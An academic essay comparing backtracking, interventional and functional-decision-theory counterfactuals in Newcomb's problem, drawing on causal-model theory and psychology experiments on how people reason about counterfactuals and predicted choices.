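*Back on track* (Gerstenberg, Bechlivanidis and Lagnado, 2013) uses Pearl's firing squad example to contrast his theory with Hiddleston's. Anne blows a whistle, Bob and Chuck both shoot, and Dan dies. The two men always shoot when they hear the whistle, they never miss, and either shot would be enough to kill. The theories disagree about whether Dan would have survived if Bob had not shot. Under Pearl's theory, an intervention stops Bob from shooting, but Anne still whistles and Chuck still shoots,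 so Dan dies. Under Hiddleston's theory, the causal laws still hold for Bob, so he doesn't shoot only if Anne doesn't whistle. Chuck then doesn't shoot either, and Dan lives.

Anne's whistle causes both shots, just as the agent's disposition causes both the choice and the prediction. The question "If Bob had not shot, would Chuck have shot?" therefore has the same structure as "If she had taken both boxes, would the predictor have foreseen one-boxing?"

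### The running example under backtracking

Nothing in the running example causes the disposition D, so we can treat it as one of the error terms. In the predictor-error model, an agent who chose one box and found the million had a one-boxing disposition, which the predictor read correctly. Agents in this model always act on their dispositions (A := D), so she could have taken both boxes only if D had been different. If the predictor had also read that two-boxing disposition correctly, it would have left the opaque box empty, and she would have had $1,000.

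The result is stranger for the rare one-boxer who found nothing because the predictor misread her. If we change D and keep the misreading, the predictor would also have misread her two-boxing disposition, so she would have found the million and gone home with $1,001,000. This result depends on treating misreading as a single switch that reverses whatever the predictor sees. If the model instead had one switch for misreading one-boxers and another for misreading two-boxers, the graph and all the probabilities would stay the same, but as a two-boxer she would have had a 99 per cent chance of getting only $1,000.

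In the choice-error model, the correctly predicted one-boxer could have taken both boxes in two ways. She might have had a two-boxing disposition, in which case the predictor would have seen it and left the box empty. Or she might have kept her one-boxing disposition but acted against it, in which case the million would still have been there. We call the second possibility a slip and leave aside whether she could choose to slip.

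Each explanation changes one error term, so the two tie if we count changes. By Hiddleston's standard, it is then false that the box would have been empty and false that it would have been full, because neither holds in both of the closest worlds. A theory that counted the altered prediction as a further change would favour the slip. A modeller could also hold D fixed, in which case the million would still be in the box.

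Another option is a fresh draw, in which the altered error terms come from their original distribution regardless of what actually happened: P_B(u*|u) = P(u*). Taking both boxes requires either a two-boxing disposition without a slip, which has probability 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, or a one-boxing disposition with a slip, which has probability 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. The box is empty only in the first case, so if the agent had taken both boxes, it would have been empty with probability 0.495/0.5 = 0.99.

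An agent who has yet to choose doesn't know her error terms. She can average over the possibilities, as Gibbard and Harper's formula does, and work out the value of each act under each rule:

| Rule for altering error terms | Model | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Predictor-error | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Fewest changes, with ties split evenly | Choice-error | $745,000 | $256,000 |
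| Disposition held fixed | Predictor-error | No general answer | No general answer |
| Disposition held fixed | Choice-error | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| Fresh draw | Either | $990,000 | $11,000 |

The figures for the even split come from this sum. With probability 0.495, the agent will take both boxes and find the opaque one empty. With probability 0.5, she will take one box, and half of that probability goes to worlds where taking both would have meant an empty box. So if she took both, the opaque box would be empty with probability 0.495 + 0.25 = 0.745.

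Allowing backtracking therefore doesn't settle the choice. In the choice-error model it supports one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on whether the disposition may change. The two models also lead to different choices under the same rule, although the predictor's stated accuracy is the same in both.

The case for two-boxing in this table is fragile, however. Where the choice-error model allows either a different disposition or a change in whether she slips, let w be the weight on a different disposition. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 + $490,000 × w, and two-boxing $501,000 − $490,000 × w, so one-boxing is worth more once w exceeds about 0.001. Someone who accepts backtracking at all can therefore recommend both boxes only by giving a different disposition almost no weight.

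The predictor-error model has no general answer when D stays fixed, because under its equations an agent can't act against her disposition. Von Kügelgen and colleagues acknowledge that a backtracking counterfactual has no solution when the supposition conflicts with the equations. The philosopher Tyrus Fisher would backtrack wherever the laws permit it and intervene only where they don't. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a more flexible combination of backtracking and intervention, in which each variable gets a switch like I, the variable that separated seeing an act from setting it. With such a switch, a different choice can be explained even in the predictor-error model by either a different disposition or an intervention, and the modeller has to decide how much weight to give each.

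### Why a fresh draw gives the evidential values

The fresh draw produced the same $990,000 and $11,000 as EDT, and this is true in general. Let z stand for everything known about what actually happened, a for the supposed act and s for a prediction. Under a fresh draw, the weight of each pair is P(u) × P(u*). The known facts restrict only u, and the supposition restricts only u*. The probability of s in the counterfactual world is therefore:

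P_B(s*|a*, z) = [P(z) × P(s and a)] / [P(z) × P(a)] = P(s|a)

The facts cancel, leaving the ordinary conditional probability. Putting these probabilities into Gibbard and Harper's formula gives EDT's formula, whatever the causal graph looks like.

The match holds only when the agent knows nothing about her own case beyond what the model specifies. Suppose she has looked into the opaque box and seen the million. EDT now conditions on what she saw, so it implies that the million will be there if she takes both boxes. The fresh draw discards her observation, so it still gives a 99 per cent chance that the box will be empty if she does. This case illustrates why von Kügelgen and colleagues describe the fresh draw as an extreme option, since it can leave out everything that happened in the case the counterfactual is about.

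Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, who study human reasoning, developed a compromise. In their model, each error term keeps its actual value with probability s, which they call stability, and otherwise gets a fresh draw. One might expect the answer in Newcomb's problem to move gradually from the evidential one to the interventional one as s rises. It hardly moves. For the correctly predicted one-boxer in the choice-error model, the probability that taking both boxes would have meant an empty box is

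(0.99 + 0.01 × s) / (1 + 0.02 × s)

This falls from 0.99 when s is 0 to about 0.98 as s approaches 1. Even when changes are very rare, something has to change for her to take both boxes. Two-boxing dispositions make up half of the original distribution and slips make up only 1 per cent, so a different disposition is about 50 times as likely as a slip to be the explanation. If only one agent in 100 had a two-boxing disposition, the two explanations would become equally likely as s approached 1.

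If s is exactly 1, nothing can change, so the supposition is impossible. A modeller who then switches to an intervention gets a probability of 0 instead of 0.98. So a backtracker can hold that the past would almost always have stayed the same and still disagree completely with the two-boxer about this counterfactual.

### Causes that backtracking cannot distinguish

Two-boxers have a more basic reason to distrust these counterfactuals. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that two models have identical backtracking counterfactuals if they give every variable the same value for each setting of the error terms, even if their arrows are completely different. The backtracking counterfactuals about X and Y are the same whether X copies Y, Y copies X, or both copy a third variable.

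In a variant of the predictor-error model, the predictor fills the box after watching the agent choose, and misperceives the choice 1 per cent of the time. Choices still match dispositions, so for each combination of disposition and error, the agent makes the same choice and finds the same contents as before, and all the backtracking counterfactuals stay the same. But the choice now causes the contents of the box, so CDT recommends taking one box instead of two. The backtracking counterfactuals don't reflect whether the choice causes the contents, which is the difference that matters most to a two-boxer. A one-boxer may answer that this difference shouldn't matter, but she can't use these counterfactuals to show that.

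Backtracking can also misattribute causes. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. Suppose the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't throw either. Then the bottle would have survived if Billy had not thrown, so his throw counts as a cause of the breakage even though his rock never touched the bottle.

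Von Kügelgen and colleagues conclude that backtracking is of limited use for working out the effects of interventions and more useful for diagnosis. In their loan example, a bank that advises an applicant to raise her income by $5,000 needs an interventional counterfactual, because the advice has to account for how the raise would affect her savings and anything else that depends on income. If she wants to understand or contest the decision, it may be more helpful to ask what sort of applicant the bank would have accepted, given how income and savings normally go together.

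In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, Stern (2016) gives a reason why people making choices, in particular, should avoid backtracking. He imagines the American football coach Pete Carroll watching a recording of the 2015 Super Bowl, which his team lost after he called a pass on its last attacking play. Carroll could ask what would have had to happen earlier in the game for him to call a run instead. But if he wants to call better plays, he should ask what a run would have led to in the circumstances he faced, because he can apply that answer whenever similar circumstances come up.

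The loan applicant and the coach are clearly right to ask what their acts would bring about. But neither case tests the disputed step, because nobody has already acted on a prediction of what they would do. If Carroll's opponents had studied his habits and lined up based on what they expected him to call, his decision to run would also have been evidence about the defence he faced. Two-boxers, unlike one-boxers, would tell him to ignore that evidence.

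### Experiments with firing squads and devices

Philosophers often argue from what people naturally mean by "if she had chosen otherwise". Psychologists have tested what people mean, using the firing squad and simple machines with the same structure. In the machines, component A switches on B and C, and B and C switch on D, so A corresponds to Anne and D to Dan.

Steven Sloman and David Lagnado published early results in "Do We 'do'?" (2005), which Gerstenberg and colleagues summarise. In one experiment, participants read that A causes B and C, that B and C each cause D, and that D definitely occurred. 80 per cent said that D would still have occurred if B had not, and 79 per cent said that A would have occurred. An intervention on B gives both answers, while Hiddleston's theory gives the opposite ones. The results were almost the same when the story described concrete events.

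In 2010, however, Lance Rips found that participants often backtracked when he asked them directly about the causes of the supposed event. Their answers depended on how common those causes were, on whether each cause was sufficient alone or only in combination, and on whether the links were certain or probable. A theory that treats every counterfactual as an intervention cannot explain this, because it always holds the causes fixed.

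Rips and Brian Edwards later found that people backtracked less when they imagined that B had "failed" than when they imagined that it had "not operated". A failure suggests a fault inside B, which leaves less reason to suppose that A was off. People also backtracked less when the links were only probable, in which case B can stay off while A is on. The running example's two models differ in these same conditions. A slip in the choice-error model resembles a failure in B, whereas the predictor-error model makes the link from disposition to choice certain.

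Gerstenberg and colleagues suspected that question order also mattered, because Sloman and Lagnado had always asked about D before A, while most of Rips and Edwards's participants worked from A towards D. They first repeated the "not operated" study with 40 online participants, who could answer in any order. The average answers to the 72 questions correlated at 0.92 with those in the original study. For a reliable device that needs both B and C to switch on D, 24 participants gave the full backtracking pattern and eight gave the interventional pattern.

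The main experiment had 320 participants, divided into eight groups of 40. Half answered about A first, then C and D, and half answered in the reverse order. The groups also differed in whether D needed one of B and C or both, and in whether the whole device started on or off. Each participant imagined B in the opposite state. The patterns of answers were as follows:

| Order of questions | Full backtracking pattern | Full interventional pattern | Neither |
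|---|---|---|---|
| Cause first (A, C, D) | 36 of 160 | 42 of 160 | 82 of 160 |
| Effect first (D, C, A) | 15 of 160 | 68 of 160 | 77 of 160 |

Asking about the effect first more than halved the number of backtrackers. Whichever question came first, about half of the participants gave answers that fitted neither theory. Gerstenberg and colleagues think people work through a device piece by piece instead of imagining a complete alternative world. Someone who has said that D would still be on has to suppose that C was on, and this then affects what she says about A.

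Neither theory predicts that the order of the questions should matter. This order effect also makes ordinary usage seem an even less reliable guide to Newcomb's problem, since asking someone about the predictor before the money might change how she reads the counterfactual. The data support Lewis's claim that counterfactuals are flexible and that context can encourage backtracking, but they give less support to the idea that people reliably return to one standard reading.

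### Do people backtrack even when they seem not to?

Lucas and Kemp report that their stability model accounts for both Sloman and Lagnado's results and Rips's. It doesn't explain the effect of question order, so Navarre, Quillien and colleagues extended it in *Explaining order effects in counterfactual reasoning* (2026). Their participants' earlier answers can become part of the imagined situation. Someone who has just said that A would have been off will probably treat this as a fact when she considers C.

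They tested the idea on the 320 participants from the order experiment. They compared four models, fitting each one to seven of the eight groups, predicting the group left out, and repeating this for every group. A lower score means a better prediction:

| Treatment of the supposition | Earlier answers carry over | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Backtracking | Yes | 64.6 |
| Intervention | Yes | 72.2 |
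| Backtracking | No | 75.4 |
| Intervention | No | 77.2 |
| Random guessing | – | 83.2 |

In the best model, participants carried over each earlier answer about two-thirds of the time. The best estimate of stability was very close to 1, so people kept the background conditions almost entirely unchanged.

Navarre and colleagues take this to mean that people always backtrack, but often to a cause that nobody asked about. A person who says that Anne would still have whistled may be imagining that Bob ignored her. This changes an unobserved cause of Bob's behaviour and gives the same answers to every other question as an intervention would. On this account, the word "failed" discourages backtracking to A because it points to a cause inside B.

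Applied to Newcomb's problem, this account would make the ordinary dispute partly about explanation. People who attribute a different choice to a last-minute slip will imagine the million still in the box, and people who attribute it to a different sort of person will imagine the million gone, though both are backtracking. The account is attractive, but it depends on one set of data about abstract machines. In its best-fitting version, A turns B on only 59 per cent of the time, although the experimenters had described that link as certain. Participants may have doubted the description, or unreliable links may let the model fit answers that have some other source.

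### Choices, and Newcomb's problem itself

Someone judging a machine from outside may reason differently from someone who has to act. Hagmayer and Sloman propose in *Decision makers conceive of their choices as interventions* (2009) that people decide using causal models and see their own choices as interventions. In their first two experiments, participants chose according to causal structure rather than the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants drew similar conclusions from a choice and from an intervention.

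This is the psychological counterpart of CDT, and it suggests that two-boxers describe a natural way to decide. It can't show that people are right to decide this way when a predictor has studied them. Most everyday choices don't affect or reveal anything important about the past, so a habit of treating choices as interventions would work well whether or not it is correct in Newcomb's problem. Hagmayer and Sloman also discuss faulty causal inferences in choice, such as self-deception.

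Studies of Newcomb's problem itself had usually found that most participants took one box. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes two of them. In a 1979 study, 17 of 19 participants took one box. In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky replaced the mysterious predictor with a computer program that relied on a database, to discourage participants from thinking that their choice might affect the past. Of their 40 participants, 65 per cent still took one box.

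The same paper also reports two online studies based on a game show. A host offers a contestant $1,000, which she may take or refuse. A machine that has made two million predictions without a mistake has already paid $1,000,000 into her bank account if it predicted that she would refuse. In the first study, 84 of 99 participants refused the $1,000, which is equivalent to one-boxing. In the second, only 31 of 92 refused it.

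The studies differed in three ways. The second version explained that the machine collected its information before the show. It also tested participants' understanding with questions about wrong predictions, whereas the first had asked only about correct ones. Finally, the participants came from a different recruitment website. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* attributes the difference in results mostly to the questions, since Shafir and Tversky had included a similar explanation and still found that most participants chose one box. Asking about wrong predictions draws attention to the cases that Horgan thought a deliberating agent should ignore.

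That explanation is plausible, but the studies can't isolate it because all three changes happened together. They also excluded about 71 per cent of participants, mostly for failing attention or comprehension checks. Still, the swing from 85 per cent to 34 per cent makes it hard to claim that most people are naturally one-boxers or two-boxers.

Participants also imagined waking the next morning with no memory of their choice, and said which choice they would prefer to learn they had made. Under CDT, taking the $1,000 can be the right choice even though learning that you took it is bad news. A two-boxer who accepts the machine's record of accuracy should hope to learn that she refused the $1,000, because she would then almost certainly be a millionaire. In the second study, only five of the 61 people who took the $1,000 said they would prefer to learn that they had refused it.

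The other 56 may not have believed that the machine's record applied to them, or may have wanted to stay consistent with the answer they had just given, as participants in the device experiments seem to have done.

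## Intervening on what the predictor reads

The two-boxer intervenes on the choice and leaves its causes as they were. The backtracker lets the causes change, but then has to say which of them would have been different. A third view keeps Pearl's interventions but applies them earlier in the causal chain, to the state of the agent that the predictor reads. The intervention then affects both the prediction and the choice.

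### Setting the disposition

In the running example, the predictor reads the disposition D, so the intervention is do(D).

In the predictor-error model, where the predictor sometimes misreads the disposition, the expected payoffs are:

- One-boxing disposition: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing disposition: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

In the choice-error model, where the agent sometimes acts against her disposition, they are:

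- One-boxing disposition: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $1,000,010
- Two-boxing disposition: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990

The interventional accuracies for the two acts had to sum to one because no path led from the choice to the prediction. A path does lead from the disposition D to the prediction, so the accuracies for the two dispositions don't have to sum to one. The prediction matches whichever disposition the intervention sets with probability 0.99 in the predictor-error model and 1 in the choice-error model.

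Intervening on the disposition gives the same figures as EDT in the predictor-error model, but the two methods can disagree. In the population used to illustrate Levi's objection, where one-boxing dispositions were very rare and agents acted out of character one time in ten, EDT recommended taking both boxes. Under do(D), however, a one-boxing disposition is worth $1,000,100 and a two-boxing disposition $900. These values don't depend on how rare one-boxing dispositions are, because the intervention overrides whatever made them rare.

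### Functional decision theory

The best-known theory of this kind is functional decision theory (FDT), which *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents as a rival to both CDT and EDT. The paper describes an agent's way of deciding as a mathematical function that takes her beliefs and goals and returns an act. An FDT agent asks which output of this function would have the best results. To compare outputs, she imagines her current method of deciding reaching a different conclusion, rather than imagining that she uses a different method.

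Two calculators on opposite sides of the globe illustrate why the prediction should then change too. Both show 7336 as the answer to 6288 + 1048, though neither influences the other. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the behaviour of two such systems *subjunctively depends* on the function they both compute. A predictor with an accurate model of the agent resembles the second calculator, because it computes the same function as she does. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe copies down what a calculator shows, her notes also depend on the function. A coincidental similarity does not create this dependence. If calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

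In the FDT agent's graph, one node stands for the output of her decision function. Arrows lead from it to her act and to the prediction, which also depends on whether the predictor makes a mistake. The prediction determines the contents of the opaque box, and the contents and the act together determine the payoff. This is the predictor-error model with the function's output in place of D. CDT evaluates each act *a* under do(Act = *a*), whereas FDT evaluates it under do(Output = *a*). Yudkowsky and Soares therefore calculate an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

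Yudkowsky and Soares get different results from EDT when a correlation doesn't come from a prediction of the agent's decision. Their version of the smoking case has a lesion in place of the gene. The lesion doesn't predict anyone's decision, so no arrow leads from the function's output to cancer, and FDT agrees with CDT that the agent may as well smoke. They support this distinction by imagining a follower of CDT who can bind herself in advance. She would commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, because this makes her more likely to get the million, but she would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because this wouldn't improve her health.

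The smoking case is awkward because it requires people to be unsure of their own desires, so Yudkowsky and Soares prefer an example about blackmail. An agent has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and sends her a letter demanding $1,000 only if exactly one of these holds: the house is sound and she will pay, or it has termites and she won't. She receives the letter. Under EDT she pays, since paying is evidence that the house is sound. Under CDT and FDT she refuses, because paying does not get rid of termites. But suppose she refuses, has termites, and wonders what would have happened if she had paid. Under CDT, she would still have had the letter and the termites, and would have lost $1,000, while under FDT she would never have received the letter.

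FDT disagrees with both rivals when both boxes are transparent and the predictor has put in the million only if it foresaw that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. An FDT agent who sees the million takes only that box. She does not update on what she sees, but it determines which output she intervenes on, here the one her function returns for a full box. If she would take both boxes on seeing no million, setting this output to one-boxing is worth $990,010 and setting it to two-boxing is worth $11,000.

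Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange. They compare it to Derek Parfit's story of a driver who is good at detecting lies and will rescue a man from the desert only if he is going to pay her $1,000 once they reach the city. Many people think he should pay when he gets there, although he is already safe. The comparison shows that intuitions don't always go against FDT, but people may think the man should pay because he promised to, whereas the player with two transparent boxes has no loan or favour to repay.

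Yudkowsky and Soares are not persuaded by the dominance argument, because they think every way of imagining alternatives has its own version of dominance. Two-boxing dominates if the prediction stays fixed while the act changes, but it does worse if the link between prediction and act stays fixed. They prefer to judge theories by how much their followers win, and they deny that the predictor rewards irrationality, since it responds only to what people will do, not how they decide. A two-boxer can still reply, as Lewis did, that one-boxers won because more money was in front of them.

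### The decision rule as an ordinary cause

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn also argued for one-boxing on causal grounds. He includes the decision situation in the causal graph as a common cause of the choice and the prediction. According to Neal, Spohn holds that the agent has in effect decided before the predictor acts, even if she has never thought about the question, because thinking about it only brings out a view she already held. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one.

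The common cause in Spohn's graph is an ordinary state of a person at a particular time, whereas FDT's is the output of a mathematical function, which has no date. This makes Spohn's graph easier to understand but more vulnerable to Neal's objection. Spohn is right by construction in the predictor-error model, where every choice follows from the disposition that the predictor examined, but in the choice-error model one agent in 100 does something that her earlier state did not determine.

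MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give a general way to draw such graphs. Each ordinary variable gets a second node, its mechanism, which determines how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule. Their graph for Newcomb's problem has arrows from the decision and the prediction to the payoff, and from each mechanism to its own variable. Another arrow runs from the decision rule to the prediction's mechanism, because the prediction depends on how the agent decides. This arrow explains why the decision and the prediction agree, so the graph no longer needs a separate node for the agent's disposition.

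All three theories can use this graph:

- EDT conditions on the decision. The decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts the arrow from the rule. The prediction stays as it was.
- FDT intervenes on the rule, which affects the payoff through both the decision and the prediction.

MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a version of CDT with two changes: it chooses a rule instead of an act, and it uses a logical notion of causation instead of a physical one. They illustrate the second change with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The agent and her opponent run the same source code. An intervention on her policy could alter only the compiled program on her own machine, which would leave her opponent's policy the same,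 or it could alter what the source code compiles to everywhere, which would change both policies. MacDermott and colleagues expect such situations to be common for AI systems, since other agents can copy or inspect an AI system's code.

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor examines the agent, so a physical arrow can run from her decision rule to the forecast. One can therefore intervene on the rule without the logical notion and its claims about mathematical functions. MacDermott and colleagues find that, even with transparent boxes, an agent following a version of CDT would take one box if she chose her rule without updating on what she sees.

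### Changing everyone's decision theory

To find the information CDT requires, MacDermott and colleagues suggest a randomised trial that assigns acts to similar agents in a way no predictor could foresee. Sjölander instead imagines randomising the decision theory that a whole population follows. A policy-maker would set it, perhaps through education, and then compare average winnings.

In his graph for Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory has arrows to her act, her beliefs about her situation and the prediction. Background factors such as age, sex and education influence all three, as well as the decision theory. No arrow joins the act and the prediction.

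Suppose that the agents' beliefs are correct and the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor foresees two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. Followers of CDT always collect the extra $1,000 but find the million less often, so on average they are ahead by

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × Δ

CDT therefore does better only if Δ is less than the ratio of the smaller prize to the larger, which is 0.001 here. If the predictor ignores people's decision theories, Δ is 0 and CDT does better by $1,000. In the predictor-error model, if adopting a theory also gives people the matching disposition, Δ is 0.98 and EDT does better by $979,000, the same gap as under do(D).

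Sjölander also proves that CDT is at least as good as any other theory that tells everyone to do the same thing, provided that the relevant beliefs are correct and a person's theory affects her payoff only through her act. Newcomb's problem violates the second condition when the predictor responds to the theory directly. That violation is the source of CDT's trouble, but it doesn't refute two-boxing. A two-boxer can welcome such an education before the forecast and still recommend taking both boxes after it.

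### When the predictor reads something else

A predictor could be highly accurate without reading anything that a lesson in decision theory would change. Neal thinks a predictor could work this way with present-day technology. It could sort participants into categories, such as people born in North America who have never taken a philosophy course, are under 180 centimetres tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. It would then predict each person's choice from what others in the same category had done.

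In one of Neal's examples, four-fifths of the population belong to a group in which 5 per cent take one box, and the rest belong to a group in which 55 per cent do. The predictor predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9 per cent of the larger one. Its predictions are then correct about 77 per cent of the time for one-boxers and two-boxers alike, far above the 50.05 per cent at which EDT starts to recommend taking one box.

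We can add a childhood trait to the running example that fixes each person's disposition D, and have the predictor read this trait, with a 1 per cent error rate, instead of D. Every combination of choice and prediction has the same probability as before. But D no longer has a causal path to the prediction, so do(D) leaves the chance of the million at 0.5. The expected payoff is then $500,000 for a one-boxing disposition and $501,000 for a two-boxing disposition. Intervening on the childhood trait would restore the figures of $990,000 and $11,000.

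The result of intervening upstream depends on whether the intervention comes before or after the point where the paths to choice and prediction divide, so a stated accuracy of 99 per cent doesn't establish that intervening there favours one box. A defender of FDT can accept this, having already said the same about smoking, but she needs a reason to intervene at the decision function rather than at an earlier cause. Her reason is that deliberating is working out what the function returns, and an agent can't settle earlier causes, such as her childhood, by deliberating.

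She can also point out that she needs only a little dependence. Suppose the predictor reads the disposition in a fraction *w* of cases and the childhood trait in the others. Under do(D), one-boxing is better if $980,000 × *w* is more than $1,000, so the predictor must read the disposition in more than about one case in 980. Neal's categories may provide some of this dependence. The predictor learns about each category by watching a sample of its members choose, and if some of them reason exactly as the agent does, an FDT agent may count their choices as outputs of her own function. It is unclear how similar two people's reasoning would have to be for this.

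Neal argues that two-boxing is right against a category predictor, starting from an *impersonal* version of the problem in which the predictor makes a single forecast for everyone. It puts the million in every opaque box if most people in the population are one-boxers, and in none if most are two-boxers. A participant knows that the majority is, say, 80 per cent, but not which act it favours. If she regards herself as typical, her probability of being in the majority is 0.8 whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends one box. But every opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than the one-boxers around them, and the usual objection that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply.

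Neal then extends the argument to categories. The agent's choice may match the forecast because of her upbringing, her genes, the books in the local library or many other influences. Neal thinks she would clearly do best to take both boxes if she knew which influences were responsible. He concludes that, since this is true for every set of influences, she should take both even without knowing which set is the real one.

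Neal reports that Arif Ahmed rejects this kind of reasoning. Ahmed says that the agent faces a different problem once she has the information, because her act is then no longer evidence about the box. Treating this difference as irrelevant would assume that EDT is wrong. That reply protects EDT, but it is less helpful to someone who defends one-boxing by intervening upstream. If neither the agent's deliberation nor her disposition affects which category she is in, changing them would not change the forecast for her.

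### When the predictor runs a copy

Neal doubts that categories could give near-perfect accuracy, such as 99.99 per cent, because a choice might depend on whether a particular memory comes to mind or whether a pencil breaks during a calculation. He concludes that the predictor would have to simulate in detail the participant's thoughts and the room she is in.

This changes what CDT recommends. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, so the simulation would be conscious. Someone facing the boxes could not tell whether she was the real participant or the simulated one. If she is real, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is simulated, "taking" one box makes the predictor put $1,000,000 in the real opaque box. With even odds, the expected advantage of one-boxing is

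0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

Neal argues for one-boxing using ordinary causation, without intervening on a disposition or function. The chooser may be the predictor's simulation, so the choice has some chance of causing the contents of the box. One-boxing is better as long as the probability of being the simulation is more than 1 in 1,001.

The calculation also assumes that a simulated participant cares how much money the real participant gets. If she didn't, she would ignore the cases in which she is simulated, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal considers this indifference bizarre, since the two have nearly identical thoughts and neither knows which one she is.

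Neal's claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation seems too strong. If nearly everyone had made up their minds for good, a predictor could predict very accurately by asking them. Neal stipulates that participants are free to reconsider, but this doesn't mean that many will. His claim is more plausible if the predictor must also be right about people who are still wavering.

He also accepts that the simulation may break the rules of the problem, because a participant who might be simulated can't be sure that the boxes have already been filled. In his view, anyone who insists on that certainty should conclude that Newcomb's problem with near-perfect prediction is impossible. He doesn't expect anyone to simulate a human perfectly, since quantum physics rules out an exact copy that leaves the original undisturbed. Copying a program on a digital computer would be easy, but he considers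 that a different problem.

FDT also recommends taking one box against a simulator, whether or not the simulation is conscious. Suppose the predictor's program reproduces every step of the agent's reasoning without being conscious. The agent then knows that she is the real participant, and Neal says she should take both boxes, as she would against a category predictor. An FDT agent takes one box, because the program still computes her decision function, just as a calculator can add without being conscious.

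### Does the agent choose her disposition?

A two-boxer can accept all of the figures for do(D) and say that they answer the wrong question. The agent in front of the boxes chooses an act. Her disposition is already there, and the predictor has already read it. If she could set both, she would want a combination that one-boxers leave out:

| Disposition and act set by intervention | Predictor-error model | Choice-error model |
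|---|---|---|
| One-boxing disposition, takes one box | $990,000 | $1,000,000 |
| One-boxing disposition, takes both boxes | $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| Two-boxing disposition, takes one box | $10,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxing disposition, takes both boxes | $11,000 | $1,000 |

A one-boxing disposition is far better than a two-boxing one, but taking both boxes adds $1,000 to the payoff with either disposition. For example, in the choice-error model, the extra $10 in $1,000,010 comes from the occasions when a person with a one-boxing disposition takes both boxes.

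Yudkowsky and Soares consider a version of this objection. An FDT agent is almost certain that her function returns one-boxing, so she is about 99 per cent certain that the million is there. The objection is that she should then take both boxes. They answer that she cannot change her act and keep the function's output the same, because her act is that output. Imagining that she takes both boxes means imagining that the function returns two-boxing, and then the predictor would probably have foreseen it.

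The answer works if D is the output of the reasoning she is now carrying out, but not if D is a state of her brain that the predictor scanned last week, because the conclusion she reaches today is a separate event and might differ from what the scan suggested. The running example allows both interpretations. In the predictor-error model, no one can have a one-boxing disposition and take both boxes, so the second row of the table describes a case that only an outside intervention could produce. In the choice-error model, one in 100 people with that disposition takes both boxes.

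If D is the output of a function, it is unclear what it means to suppose that D had been different. A function that returns one-boxing for a certain input does so by logical necessity, so in no possible world does it return anything else for that input. Supposing that it returned two-boxing is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible supposition a *counterpossible*, and they have no agreed account of when an interesting one is true. Lewis's ranking of possible worlds cannot help, because the supposition is true in none of them.

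Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT, but they consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although either the conjecture or its denial is probably a contradiction. An FDT agent also needs only a small part of a general theory. She has to work out how a prediction of her act would vary with her function's output, and people already do something similar when they notice that someone is predicting them.

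The mathematical comparison supports only part of what FDT needs. Nobody knows whether the conjecture is true, so a mathematician can treat it as possibly false. An agent who hasn't started to deliberate may be equally uncertain about her function's output. But an FDT agent who is nearly sure that she will one-box still has to evaluate two-boxing, which by then she believes to be impossible.

Changing the supposition doesn't avoid the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares consider an agent who asks what would happen if she used a different decision function, which is possible. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually uses. To make the prediction match her act, she must imagine that predictors of her actual function forecast what the different function would do, and this brings back the impossible supposition.

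The physical graph that MacDermott and colleagues draw for Newcomb's problem avoids counterpossibles, because a person's decision rule could have been different. Pearl's method also gives a clear meaning to intervening on that rule. But the predictor has already examined the rule, so the two-boxer can repeat that it is too late for the agent to choose it. Reading D as the output of a function, rather than as a physical state, answers this objection but depends on a counterpossible.

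Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct graph of what depends on what, including an arrow from her function's output to the prediction. They apply Pearl's do operator to this graph and do not define an operation for supposing that a mathematical statement is true. They grant that no one has shown how to discover arrows like the one to the prediction by observation and experiment, as Pearl did for causal arrows, and that his framework may not be able to represent such arrows at all.

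## Whether a predicted choice can be an intervention

Two-boxers who use causal models work out what would happen if something outside the model set the agent's choice. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has studied the person who makes the choice. Whether anything outside the model could set that choice depends on what "intervention" means.

An intervention is always possible as an operation on a model, because we can replace the equation for the choice even if nothing in the world could bring about what the new equation describes.

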